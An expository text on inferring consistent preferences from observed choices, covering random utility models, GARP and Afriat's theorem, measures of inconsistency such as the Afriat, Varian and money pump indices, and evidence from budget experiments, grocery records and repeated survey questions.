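# Identifying consistent preferences from observed choices

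## Preferences, choices and the sources of inconsistency

Economists, psychologists, marketers and builders of recommender systems infer what people prefer from what they choose. They treat a choice of A over B as a sign that the chooser ranks A higher. This inference produces contradictory rankings when the same person picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Friday. Such reversals are common. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that survey researchers have found for at least 75 years that about 25% of respondents give different answers to the same question on two occasions, even if nothing material has changed and they do not remember the first time.

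Suppose that A is fruit and B is cake, and that the person chooses between them in an office canteen. At least five explanations fit her two choices:

- Noise, which is error that varies at random from one occasion to the next. She prefers fruit on both days, and on Friday her attention slipped. Next Friday she will probably take fruit.
- A changed preference. She went off fruit during the week and will go on choosing cake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists habit, imitation and parental influence among the causes that researchers have proposed for such changes.
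- Several preferences, each with its own context. She trains on Monday evenings and rests on Fridays, and she ranks food differently for the two. A similar case comes from Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, whose character Alice ranks room temperatures one way for relaxing and another way for exercise.
- An effect of presentation. On Friday the cake came with the set lunch unless she asked to swap it. A default like this is a frame: a feature of how a choice reaches the chooser that changes her choice but not her preference. The effect can be very large. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after hire, 25% to 43% of employees had enrolled where they had to opt in, and 86% to 96% where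 enrolment was automatic.
- A systematic mistake, which is a choice against her preference that recurs whenever the question comes up. On Monday she ordered hours ahead. On Friday she chose at the counter, hungry, and took the cake that she regrets every week.

A systematic mistake can affect a choice made on one day but not on another, because the days differ in how far off the consequences are. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who gives half weight to everything in the future. An investment lowers her utility by 4 units on the day she makes it and raises it by 6 units one period later. Viewed well in advance, both amounts count half, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and she plans to make it. When the day comes, the loss counts in full, the sum is −4 + 3 = −1, and she backs out. Her reversal is not random, and she will repeat it next time. Calling it a mistake requires the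 further judgement that her plan expresses her aims better than her choice on the day. Someone who rejects that judgement could describe her as having two preferences.

Her Monday and Friday choices can't show which of the five explanations is right, since each would produce the same choices. The difference matters to anyone choosing on her behalf. If the cause was noise, she should get fruit. If her preference changed, she should get cake. If she has two preferences, the right dish depends on the day. If the default caused Friday's choice, that choice is little evidence of her preference until somebody finds out what she chooses without a default. If Friday's cake was a systematic mistake, she is better off with fruit, even though she will choose cake every Friday.

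Choices that seem inconsistent may not be, because the options may have differed between occasions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl when the alternative is nothing, but takes an apple when there is also an orange. Her choices are consistent if taking the last piece of fruit is treated as a different option from taking one of two. But an analyst who can redescribe options freely can also treat "fruit on Monday" and "fruit on Friday" as different options, and then no set of choices could ever be inconsistent. Any test of consistency therefore depends on first deciding which differences between occasions count.

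### Preference, utility and transitivity

From here on, "preference" means a stable ranking of options by how well they serve the chooser's aims. Observed choices may or may not reveal it. Some economists use the word more narrowly. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers the dispute up to the present. If choices define preferences, nobody can choose against her own preference, so it makes no sense to call a choice a mistake. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and others reply that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions that also depend on beliefs. For example, a student who picks a degree because she is wrong about where it leads has not shown that she prefers where she ends up.

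A person's preference is complete if, for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. It is transitive if a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a higher number means a higher rank. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference is complete and transitive (infinite sets need further conditions). Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preference as utilities of 100, 2 and 0.

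Choices are consistent if a single ranking could have produced them without error. Suppose that a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A utility function behind these choices would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together imply u(A) > u(A), a contradiction. Each of the six possible rankings without ties conflicts with at least one of the three choices, so the choices are inconsistent.

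Someone who values A, B and C exactly equally may choose any of them each time, even if the choices form a cycle or reverse from one day to another, so a test of consistency needs some evidence that a preference is strict. Willingness to pay can provide that evidence. In the money pump, an old argument for transitivity, a stamp collector with a cyclic preference pays 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of her earlier swaps, which critics dispute. Prices in purchase records can also show that a preference is strict, and the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) uses them to forbid cycles that include a strict preference.

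Choices can form a cycle even without noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. To illustrate with made-up scores, suppose the red, green and blue balls score 2, 1 and 0 in box 1; 0, 2 and 1 in box 2; and 1, 0 and 2 in box 3. Suppose also that the buyer overlooks any difference of one point. She takes box 1 over box 2 for its red ball, box 2 over box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 over box 1 for its blue ball. She will make the same choices every time, because she cannot see that the boxes are tied at 3 points each.

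### Random utility and the logit model

Statistical work on choice usually makes room for error by adding randomness to utility. In a random utility model each option has a fixed utility plus a random term, the random term takes a new value on each occasion, and the person picks the option with the higher total. If the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is the logit model. Its log-odds of choosing A over B equal the utility difference:

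$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = u(A)-u(B), \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

If the utility difference between two options is 1.39, the odds of choosing the better one are 4 to 1, since $e^{1.39}$ is about 4, and the person chooses it 80% of the time. Her noise rate on this question, the probability that noise makes her choose against her preference, is 20%. If her errors on Monday and Friday are independent, the two choices disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A reversal is therefore unremarkable even in someone with a fairly definite preference.

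In the logit model, most errors occur on near-ties, which are pairs of options that the chooser values almost equally. She errs 45% of the time when the utility difference is 0.2, but only about 5% of the time when it is 3. If she answers 50 questions of each kind, she will make about 25 errors, 22 or 23 of them on the near-ties.

*Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* cites evidence from risky choices and from choices over time that people become less consistent as options get closer in value. The evidence fits the formula only loosely, however. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, earlier questions brought subjects very close to indifference between two options, and 70.8% of them chose the same option when they faced that choice again. *Ambiguity preferences for health* found 76% in a similar test. If subjects had been exactly indifferent and only independent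 noise had determined their choices, about 50% would have chosen the same option again. Either they were some way from indifference, or something besides fresh noise, such as memory, kept their answers consistent.

*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants knew that each question would come several times in a row, and 71% still gave different answers to the same question. They switched almost only on "hard" questions, where neither option was clearly better, but differences in expected utility poorly predicted which questions those were. Some participants (29%) also paid for a coin flip to decide for them, which is hard to describe as a slip. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that some people want to randomize, perhaps because they cannot compare the options, and that this desire operates alongside errors and shifting tastes.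 The desire to randomize is a sixth explanation of the canteen choices, and it cannot be distinguished from noise in a record of choices alone.

The formula does not specify what the random term represents. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) considers it natural, in economics experiments, to interpret noise in the measurements as noise in people's decisions around an underlying preference. But *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that choices pooled from many people also look random when each person is perfectly consistent, because their preferences differ. Even for one person, *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) distinguishes models in which utility fluctuates and the person always maximizes it, models in which utility is fixed and the choice rule is random, and models in which the person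 draws a whole preference from a set and follows it without error. Fluctuating utility with Gumbel noise and fixed utility with a logit choice rule give identical choice probabilities, so they cannot be distinguished however many choices are observed.

The shape of the noise is also an assumption, and *Time will tell* (2018) warns that this assumption may drive the results. For example, suppose that A is worth 4 more than B on 40% of occasions and 1 less on the other 60%. On average A is worth 1 more, but the person chooses B most of the time, and a logit model fitted to her choices ranks B first.

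### What an error guarantee states

An error guarantee is a proven bound on how often a learned preference ranks options wrongly. For the canteen, it might state that, with 95% confidence, a ranking learned from 2,000 of this person's choices puts at most 5% of the pairs on the menu in the wrong order. The 95% confidence level means that the ranking may exceed the 5% error limit in up to one sample in twenty, because some samples are unrepresentative. The guarantee covers only pairs on this menu. A ranking that gets every near-tie wrong could still meet the limit if near-ties make up less than 5% of those pairs. On another menu, full of near-ties, the same ranking could be wrong most of the time without violating the guarantee.

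Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between the same two options, with independent errors and a noise rate of 20%, and we take the option chosen more often as the preferred one. This ranking is wrong 20% of the time after one answer, about 10% after three and about 2% after nine. If the options are nearly tied and the noise rate is 45%, it takes roughly 270 answers to reduce the chance of error to 5%.

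These figures hold only if the person is more often right than wrong on the question. If the person makes a systematic mistake, nine repeats yield nine wrong answers, and the calculation gives high confidence in the wrong ranking. Every guarantee about preferences, as opposed to choices, depends on some such assumption about how the two are related, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot test that assumption.

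A consistency filter discards choices, questions or people that fail a test of consistency before anyone learns a preference from the rest, called the retained data. It might drop the fruit-or-cake question because the two answers disagree, or drop the person entirely because her purchases violate GARP. A filter can remove errors, but it also changes which questions and people the data represent, and therefore the population that a guarantee covers.

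### Predicting choices and serving the chooser

People infer preferences for two purposes, to predict what someone will choose and to learn what would benefit them. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that rationalize observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. The two coincide when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They may well differ when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, because workers in surveys on average rate such stock as less risky than a diversified fund.

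Systematic mistakes are useful for predicting choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that predicts she will smoke tomorrow will be right, but if it infers from her smoking what she values, it will be wrong. Adding random noise to the model does not help, because an error that recurs daily does not look random. Her choices may be consistent with one another, so a filter that removes inconsistent choices would keep them all.

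Noise has nearly the opposite effects. It limits how accurately anyone can predict choices. At a noise rate of 20%, someone who knew the chooser's preference perfectly would still mispredict one choice in five. When the aim is to learn what serves her, collecting enough answers mostly overcomes the noise. Errors at near-ties also do her little harm. In the example with 50 near-ties and 50 clear questions, the near-ties account for about nine-tenths of her errors, but she loses about 4.5 units of utility on them in total, compared with about 7 on the two or three errors at clear questions.

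Anyone can check a prediction against a person's next choice, but no such check exists for claims about what serves her. Beshears and colleagues discuss six methods for identifying normative preferences, including asking people directly and making them choose without a default, but consider none of them ideal. A person may also choose out of concern for others or loyalty to a tradition rather than for her own welfare, and an analyst who counted every such choice as a mistake would be substituting his aims for hers.

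## Testing one record of purchases for consistency

The canteen choices came without prices. A purchase record includes them, and they tell an analyst what else the buyer could have had for her money. If she buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, economists call the first bundle directly revealed preferred to the second. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less, because she could have taken it and had money left for a little more of everything. (This assumes that she would always rather have more of a good than less.)

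A buyer purchases two goods in each of two weeks. In the first week the prices are (2, 1), meaning 2 per unit of the first good and 1 per unit of the second. She buys the bundle (5, 2), which is 5 units of the first good and 2 of the second, and pays 12. In the second week the prices are (1, 2), and she buys (2, 5), again for 12. In each week the other week's bundle would have cost only 9. Her purchases are therefore inconsistent, because they show a strict preference for each bundle over the other.

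### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Contradictions can also involve more than two purchases. GARP forbids any chain in which each bundle is directly revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly directly revealed preferred to the first. An older condition, the weak axiom, forbids only contradictions between two purchases. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out that a buyer with complete preferences satisfies the weak axiom even if those preferences are not transitive, so checking only pairs of purchases does not test transitivity.

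In 1967 Sidney Afriat proved that a finite record satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous and increasing utility function explains it. A function explains a record if it gives each week's bundle at least as much utility as anything else the buyer could have afforded that week.

One half of the proof uses the same contradiction as the earlier argument about cycles of choices. If a utility function explained a record that violates GARP, some bundle would have less utility than itself.

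The other half starts from a record that satisfies GARP and builds a utility function for it. Let $x_t$ be the bundle from week $t$ and $p_t$ that week's prices, so that $p_t\cdot x_s$ is what week $s$'s bundle would have cost in week $t$. Each week needs two numbers: $u_t$, the utility of its bundle, and $\lambda_t>0$, the utility of an extra unit of money in that week. They have to satisfy

$$u_s \le u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)\qquad\text{for every pair of weeks } s,t.$$

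GARP makes it possible to choose these numbers from the top of the ranking down. Ties aside, when the buyer took a lower-ranked bundle she could not afford any higher-ranked one, so for the higher-ranked bundles the cost difference $p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$ is positive. A low enough $u_t$ satisfies the inequalities in one direction, and a large enough $\lambda_t$ then satisfies them in the other. The utility function is

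$$U(x)=\min_t\,\bigl[u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\bigr].$$

The utility function equals $u_t$ at week $t$'s bundle, $x_t$. Any other bundle $x$ the buyer could have afforded in week $t$ satisfies $p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\le 0$, so its utility is at most $u_t$, as the theorem requires.

For the buyer in the example, the inequalities are $u_2\le u_1-3\lambda_1$ and $u_1\le u_2-3\lambda_2$. If the $\lambda$s are positive, the first requires $u_2<u_1$ and the second requires $u_1<u_2$, so both cannot hold. Suppose instead that she had bought more of whichever good was cheaper that week, (2, 8) in the first week and (8, 2) in the second. Each bundle costs 12 in its own week and 18 in the other. Setting both $u$s to 0 and both $\lambda$s to 1 then satisfies the inequalities and gives a bundle $(x, y)$ a utility equal to the smaller of $2x+y$ and $x+2y$, minus 12.

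### Measuring how far a record is from consistent

A record of purchases either passes or fails GARP, and one small inconsistency among hundreds of purchases is enough to fail. Economists have proposed several indices to measure how serious a failure is.

Afriat's own index, the critical cost efficiency index, multiplies every budget by the same factor $e$ and counts a bundle as affordable only if it fits the reduced budget. The index is the largest $e$ that removes all violations (or, in borderline cases, the limit of the values that do). In the example, each rejected bundle cost 9 out of a budget of 12. At $e=0.75$, each costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and the cycle is no longer a violation. The index is therefore 0.75, which means that some utility function ranks each of her purchases at least as high as every bundle that was at least 25% cheaper.

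The Varian index, named after Hal Varian, allows a different factor for each purchase and uses the smallest total adjustment that removes the contradictions. In the example, shrinking one of the two budgets to just under 9 is enough, so the average reduction is 12.5% instead of 25%. The difference grows with the length of the record. If the buyer makes 20 further purchases that create no new cycle, her Afriat efficiency is still 0.75, as if she had been that careless every week, while the average reduction in the Varian index falls to about 1%. However, shrinking either budget works equally well, so the index can't be used to tell which of the two contradictory purchases was the error.

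Martijn Houtman and J. Maks proposed counting the fewest purchases that an analyst must drop for the rest to satisfy GARP. Here that number is one, and dropping either purchase works. Some researchers instead report the share that remains, which is 50% for the two purchases and 95% for the record of 22. The Houtman-Maks index does not measure how much money was at stake, and finding the smallest set to drop is slow for long records. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in general.

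Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) introduced the money pump index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They imagine a trader who knows the buyer's habits. He buys (2, 5) in the first week and (5, 2) in the second, for 9 each, and sells her each bundle in the other week for 12. He makes 6 on her total spending of 24, so the index is 6/24, or 25%. For a longer cycle, the index is the sum of the savings she passed over at each step, divided by her total spending.

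On long cycles, the Afriat and money pump indices can disagree completely, because the Afriat index depends only on the comparison with the smallest proportional saving. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which two comparisons hold with equality and only the third involves any saving. In one version, the buyer spends 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and could have bought an earlier bundle for 0.01 instead of making the last purchase. Her money pump index is 0.99/1.2, or 82.5%, but her Afriat efficiency is a perfect 1, because shrinking the budgets even slightly breaks the two equalities and so removes the cycle.

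### How often a random buyer would pass

Passing GARP is weak evidence of consistent preferences if a buyer who chose at random would usually pass too, as she would on the two budgets in the example. The first budget line runs from (6, 0) to (0, 12) and crosses the second at (4, 4). Only the bundles between (6, 0) and (4, 4), a third of the line, were also affordable in the second week. Only a third of the second line was affordable in the first week. She violates GARP only if both choices fall in these thirds, which happens one time in nine if she picks a point uniformly at random on each line.

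More purchases make the test harder to pass. If the same random buyer makes five purchases at each set of prices, she violates GARP whenever at least one choice on each line falls in the critical third. The probability is $(1-(2/3)^5)^2$, or about 75%. Adding budgets that never cross doesn't make the test harder. For example, if a buyer gets richer while prices stay the same, she can't violate GARP as long as she spends her whole budget each time.

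In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating random choices on the budgets that the buyers actually faced and reporting the share of simulated records that fail. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) describes how later researchers combined this with an idea of Reinhard Selten's to measure predictive success, which is the share of real buyers who pass minus the share of random buyers who pass. If every real buyer passes on the two budgets above, predictive success is only 1 − 8/9, or 0.11. If 60% pass the test with ten purchases, it is 0.60 − 0.25, or 0.35, so the second test is better evidence for utility maximization even though more real buyers fail it.

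Both measures depend on what "random" means, and with many goods the usual definition can make random purchases look more consistent than real ones. Echenique and colleagues studied two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households, of which 396 violated GARP. When they replaced the real purchases with random ones, drawing the share of spending on each good from a uniform distribution, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated it. The pass rates were therefore about 20% for real households and 99% for simulated ones, which puts predictive success near −0.8.

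*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) offers a likely explanation. It proves that, under stated conditions on prices, the chance that uniformly random budget shares violate GARP falls exponentially with the number of goods. Suppose two weeks' budgets are equal, and some prices double between them while others halve. A basket spread evenly over many goods then costs more at the other week's prices, because a doubling adds more to the bill than a halving takes off. Neither basket is affordable in the other week, so the purchases reveal no preference and can't conflict. Real households buy the same few products repeatedly, and their baskets are more often affordable in other weeks.

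Cherchye and colleagues use a test that doesn't require picking a distribution. They keep the buyer's budgets fixed, shuffle the proportions in which she bought the goods among those budgets, and compute the Afriat efficiency for each shuffle. If at most 5% of the shuffled records have an efficiency at least as high as the real one, they reject the hypothesis that she ignored prices. In their illustration with nine purchases, the buyer violates GARP but has an efficiency of 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible shuffles have an efficiency at least that high. This comparison gives a reason to call her approximately rational, which a fixed cut-off doesn't. Researchers commonly use cut-offs of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and Varian admitted that he suggested 0.95 mainly for sentimental reasons.

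The shuffling test still needs a fair number of purchases. Two purchases allow only two arrangements, so the test could never reject randomness at the 5% level. In simulations with two goods, eight purchases and buyers who wasted at most 1%, Cherchye and colleagues rejected randomness 55% of the time at the 10% level. With 20 purchases, they rejected it almost always. The test can't detect consistency in a buyer who wants two units of cereal with every unit of milk, because that person buys in the same proportions whatever the prices, so shuffling changes nothing.

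### Why every index has a blind spot or a jump

Ideally, an index would be accurate, giving a perfect score to all consistent records and no others, and continuous, so that a tiny change in a purchase changes the score only slightly. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) prove in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* that no index can be both.

Their example uses the same prices as before. The buyer again takes (2, 5) in the second week, but in the first she takes (4, 4). That bundle costs 12 in both weeks, while (2, 5) would have cost 9 in the first, so (4, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to (2, 5). But (2, 5) is also revealed preferred to (4, 4), though only weakly, because the two bundles cost the same in the second week. Her purchases therefore violate GARP. If she had bought slightly less of the first good in the first week and spent the difference on the second, that bundle would have been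 slightly too expensive in the second week and GARP would have held. The table shows the results of moving the first purchase along its budget line while keeping the second at (2, 5).

| First-week bundle | Its cost in week 2 | GARP | Afriat efficiency | Varian, average reduction | Money pump index | Purchases to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 9 | fails | 0.75 | 12.5% | 25% | 1 |
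| (4.5, 3) | 10.5 | fails | 0.875 | 6.25% | 18.75% | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 12 | fails | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 1 |
| (3.99, 4.02) | 12.03 | holds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Afriat and Varian indices change smoothly but give (4, 4) a perfect score although GARP fails. The money pump and Houtman-Maks indices detect the failure but jump when the bundle moves by a hundredth of a unit. The proof that no index can be both accurate and continuous starts with a sequence of consistent records that approaches the record with (4, 4). An accurate index gives each of them a perfect score. If the index is also continuous, it must give the limit a perfect score too, which is inaccurate because the limit fails GARP. Chen, Lanier and Quah show by induction on the number of purchases that the problem arises for every record whose cycles all contain a link where the chosen bundle costs exactly as much as the alternative.

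The continuous indices have a weaker form of accuracy. They give an inconsistent record a perfect score only if arbitrarily small changes to the bundles would make it consistent. This also holds for the swaps index, which measures how many affordable bundles were better than the one the buyer took. This weaker accuracy seems tolerable for grocery data with errors in the recorded prices, but Chen, Lanier and Quah are more concerned, because a buyer who repeats such purchases loses money each time, even if no positive lower bound on the loss exists. A continuous index also gives the same perfect score to a record with one borderline cycle and a record with fifty. Chen, Lanier and Quah see no principled way to decide which kind of index is better.

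The conflict can disappear if the analyst assumes more about preferences. It does so for homothetic utility, where doubling two bundles never changes which one the buyer prefers, and for expected utility with risk aversion. In both cases, if a sequence of records that fit the model converges, its limit also fits the model.

### Ranking bundles from an inconsistent record

The same problem affects attempts to learn what the buyer prefers. Most inconsistent records have no best-fitting utility function whose ranking could be taken as her preferences. With the (4, 4) record, every continuous and increasing utility function implies some waste, but the waste can be as small as one likes, so for every function there is another that fits better.

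Chen, Lanier and Quah therefore call one bundle robustly preferred to another if there is some utility function such that every function that fits at least as well ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. An analyst can then ignore functions that fit badly without finding the best one. Robust preference is transitive, but it often leaves a pair of bundles unranked.

The ranking of bundles depends on the measure of fit. The buyer originally purchased (5, 2) and (2, 5). Under Afriat's measure, the best-fitting utility functions allow 25% waste in both weeks, and all of them rank the two bundles as equally good. Under Varian's measure, attributing the inconsistency entirely to one purchase gives a better fit. Attributing it to the first ranks (2, 5) higher, while attributing it to the second ranks (5, 2) higher, so neither bundle is robustly preferred and her preference between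 them can't be determined from the record.

In practice the disagreement may be modest. Chen, Lanier and Quah applied the method to supermarket data from 267 American households that regularly bought soda, observed for a median of 44 two-week periods. They had removed households that bought soda too rarely or in too small amounts, and a few that scored very badly on the Varian index, so the panel is more consistent than shoppers in general. Even so, only 16 of the 267 households satisfied GARP.

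For each household, the method puts a lower and an upper bound on the increase in other soft drinks needed to make up for a 25% cut in soda. Up to the lower bound, the data show a robust preference for the original drinks, and from the upper bound, they show a robust preference for the new ones. The median lower bound was a 10% increase and the median upper bound was 63%. At an increase of 40%, roughly 10% of households preferred the original drinks and 40% preferred the new ones, while for the remaining half the two could not be ranked.

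The three measures of fit gave similar results here. The lower figures correlated at 0.78 or more across measures and the upper figures at 0.91 or more. The measures differed more in which households they ranked as most consistent. The rank correlation was 0.92 between the Afriat and Varian indices but only 0.44 between the Afriat and Houtman-Maks indices. The choice of index therefore matters more for grading households than for learning what they prefer. The Varian index gave narrower ranges than the Afriat index for 92% of households, which is a practical reason to use it.

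### Budget experiments

An analyst studying shop purchases doesn't control prices and never sees the whole budget, but an experimenter can choose budgets that cross often. The best-known large study is *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

Each participant faced 25 randomly drawn budget lines and divided points between two accounts on each. The slope of the line set how many points in one account a participant had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round, then one of the two accounts with equal probability, and paid €0.25 for every point in that account. The task is a choice between risky assets with known odds, and Choi and colleagues could rule out differences in information or hidden constraints as explanations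 of inconsistency.

The average Afriat efficiency was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's violations. An earlier laboratory experiment with students and staff at Berkeley had found an average of 0.954, even though its test used 50 budgets and was harder to pass. In the Dutch sample, low-income participants scored 3.3 percentage points below high-income ones, and older participants 5.1 points below younger ones.

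The finding that drew the most attention is that households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher for consistency had 15–19% more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family structure. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a decision-making ability that applies outside the laboratory. The estimate hardly changed when they added variables that should reflect other causes of wealth, such as income in earlier years. But consistency was not randomly assigned, so the result is still a correlation, and it comes from a sample of about 500 households with a fairly large standard error.

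### Shopping records

If consistency is a general ability, people who score well in an experiment should also score well in the supermarket. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with customers of a Chinese retail chain. They had 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases for 6,144 frequent shoppers, and 1,055 of them also made 22 budget choices much like the Dutch ones. Scores from the experiment and the supermarket were uncorrelated, whichever index the researchers used.

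Scores in three experimental tasks (about risk, sharing money and food) were moderately correlated among another 302 shoppers, so the experiments measure something that carries over across tasks. Supermarket scores from different product categories or different years were generally only weakly correlated. A score that hardly predicts the same shopper's score in another year is unlikely to predict much else. Chen, Liu and colleagues also found that supermarket choices were more random than experimental ones, and that their consistency varied with season, time of day, discounts and shopping experience. The supermarket scores therefore partly reflect the conditions of shopping rather than the shopper.

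The households that Echenique and colleagues studied bought their groceries at four stores in a Midwestern city between 1991 and 1993. Grouping the purchases into 26 four-week periods gave 325 pairs of periods per household. Although 80% of households violated GARP, the median household had only two contradictory pairs, and checking longer chains revealed violations in just one more household. The median money pump index was about 6% of food spending, or roughly $13 a month. Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four purchases, because 26 periods allow about $4\times10^{25}$ possible cycles. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) applies a faster method to the same households and reports nearly the same figures, with household medians that average 5.87% instead of 5.92%.

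A 6% loss could come from inconsistent choices or from errors in the price data. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some customers paid less because they had coupons. They tested whether price errors as large as the typical coupon discount could explain the violations, and could not reject that explanation for any household. But their test rejects too rarely by design, and it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period. The result is therefore compatible with these households being perfectly consistent, but isn't strong evidence for it.

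Violations can also come from changing tastes. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) contrasts two descriptions of a GARP violation, as a change in preferences or as wasted money. Waste is easier to measure because it requires only prices and quantities, whereas nobody observes preferences, but it is no more likely to be the cause. A household that stopped liking coffee halfway through the two years might appear to waste money in every index, even if each purchase suited it at the time.

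Echenique and colleagues argue that large changes in taste would have produced a large money pump index, so the small index they found supports stable preferences. They also found no sign that comparisons between summer and winter purchases were less consistent than others, even for ice cream. The argument is weaker than it looks because the money pump cost of a change in taste is proportional to the change in prices. If prices barely move, a household's tastes can change a good deal while barely raising the index.

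Surveys also show small departures from GARP. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, reanalyzed a survey in which residents of the southern Appalachians chose between plans to restore streams, forests and bird populations at various costs. He fitted a separate utility function to each household and added errors only where the household's choices would otherwise have violated GARP. He found that 97% of the choices needed no error. The average error was worth about $0.75, compared with about $75 in a standard random utility model of the same data.

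The gap shows how much of the "noise" in a random utility model can come from its assumptions about the shape of utility and the distribution of errors. Some of the 97% of answers may still contain noise, because a flexible function fitted to one household can absorb errors that don't create a contradiction. The flexibility also makes estimates less precise. Banzhaf could only place the average household's willingness to pay for a set of improvements between $44 and $210, while the standard model gave a single figure of $49.

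### What a high score cannot show

In the Dutch experiment, a participant who put every point into the first account, whatever the exchange rate, would have an Afriat efficiency of 1, because her choices maximize a utility function equal to the number of points in that account. But both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so when the exchange rate favored the second account, she could have had the same chance of a bigger prize by choosing it. Choosing the first account in those cases isn't sensible under any attitude to risk.

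Choi and colleagues test for such mistakes by adding each choice's mirror image to the record. Since the accounts are interchangeable, a participant who takes (5, 2) at prices (2, 1) should be just as willing to take (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). These two purchases, the example used throughout, together violate GARP. A single choice that favours the more expensive account is therefore enough to fail the test. With the mirror images included, average efficiency fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The test works only because the experimenters knew that an account's label shouldn't matter to participants, and researchers seldom know anything comparable about the purchases in a supermarket record.

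Choices distorted by a systematic mistake still pass GARP if they fit a single ranking, like those of the daily smoker who wishes to quit. A shopper who always takes the brand at eye level also passes if the shop never rearranges its shelves. Choi and colleagues add that some people may be consistent because they find the problem too hard and fall back on a simple rule that produces orderly choices, so the ranking an analyst infers reflects the rule rather than their preferences.

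Even a buyer who makes no mistakes may reveal very little about her preferences. The shopper who bought (2, 8) at prices (2, 1) and (8, 2) at prices (1, 2) has a perfect score on every index. Her purchases don't show whether she would have preferred (4, 5), which would have cost 13 in the first week and 14 in the second, more than the 12 she spent each week. One utility function that explains her purchases ranks (4, 5) above both bundles she bought, and another ranks it below both.

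## Asking the same question twice, or in two ways

A purchase record seldom contains the same choice twice, because prices and budgets change from week to week. An experimenter, however, can ask someone exactly the same question again. If one answer changes, there are as many possible explanations as there were for the two canteen choices, but the pattern of answers over many questions often narrows them down.

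### What agreement shows about noise

Suppose that a person answers in line with her preference with probability $p$, independently each time. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If her answers agree 68% of the time, the square root is 0.6 and $p$ is 0.8, so her noise rate is 20%. By the same formula, the 25% of survey respondents who change their answers would imply a noise rate of about 15%, if each question has two possible answers and everyone is equally noisy on every question.

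Suppose instead that respondents flip a coin on half of the questions and never err on the other half. They would again change 25% of their answers, but their average noise rate would be 25%. In general, if $\bar e$ is the average noise rate and $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ is its variance across people and questions, the share of changed answers is

$$1-a=2\bar e(1-\bar e)-2\,\mathrm{Var}(e).$$

Any variation in noise rates therefore raises agreement, and the simple formula makes the answers look less noisy than they are.

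Noise rates vary between questions and between people. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, analyzed the answers of 327 people who chose between gambles in ten pairs and answered every question twice. The estimated noise rates ranged from 4% to 13% across questions. Among the 183 people who reversed themselves at most once, no question had a noise rate above 4%, while among the other 144 the rates ranged from 9% to 32%. Sorting people by their reversals exaggerates this difference, because some of the 183 were merely lucky, but luck can't explain all of it. If everyone had been equally noisy, only about 55 people would have had no reversals, whereas the reported rates imply that roughly 100 had none.

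Agreement measures how repeatable an answer is, not how often it is right. A $p$ of 0.2 also gives 68% agreement, and a systematic mistake doesn't lower agreement. Remembering the first answer can raise agreement, so experimenters usually put other questions between the repeats.

### Varying the time between repeats

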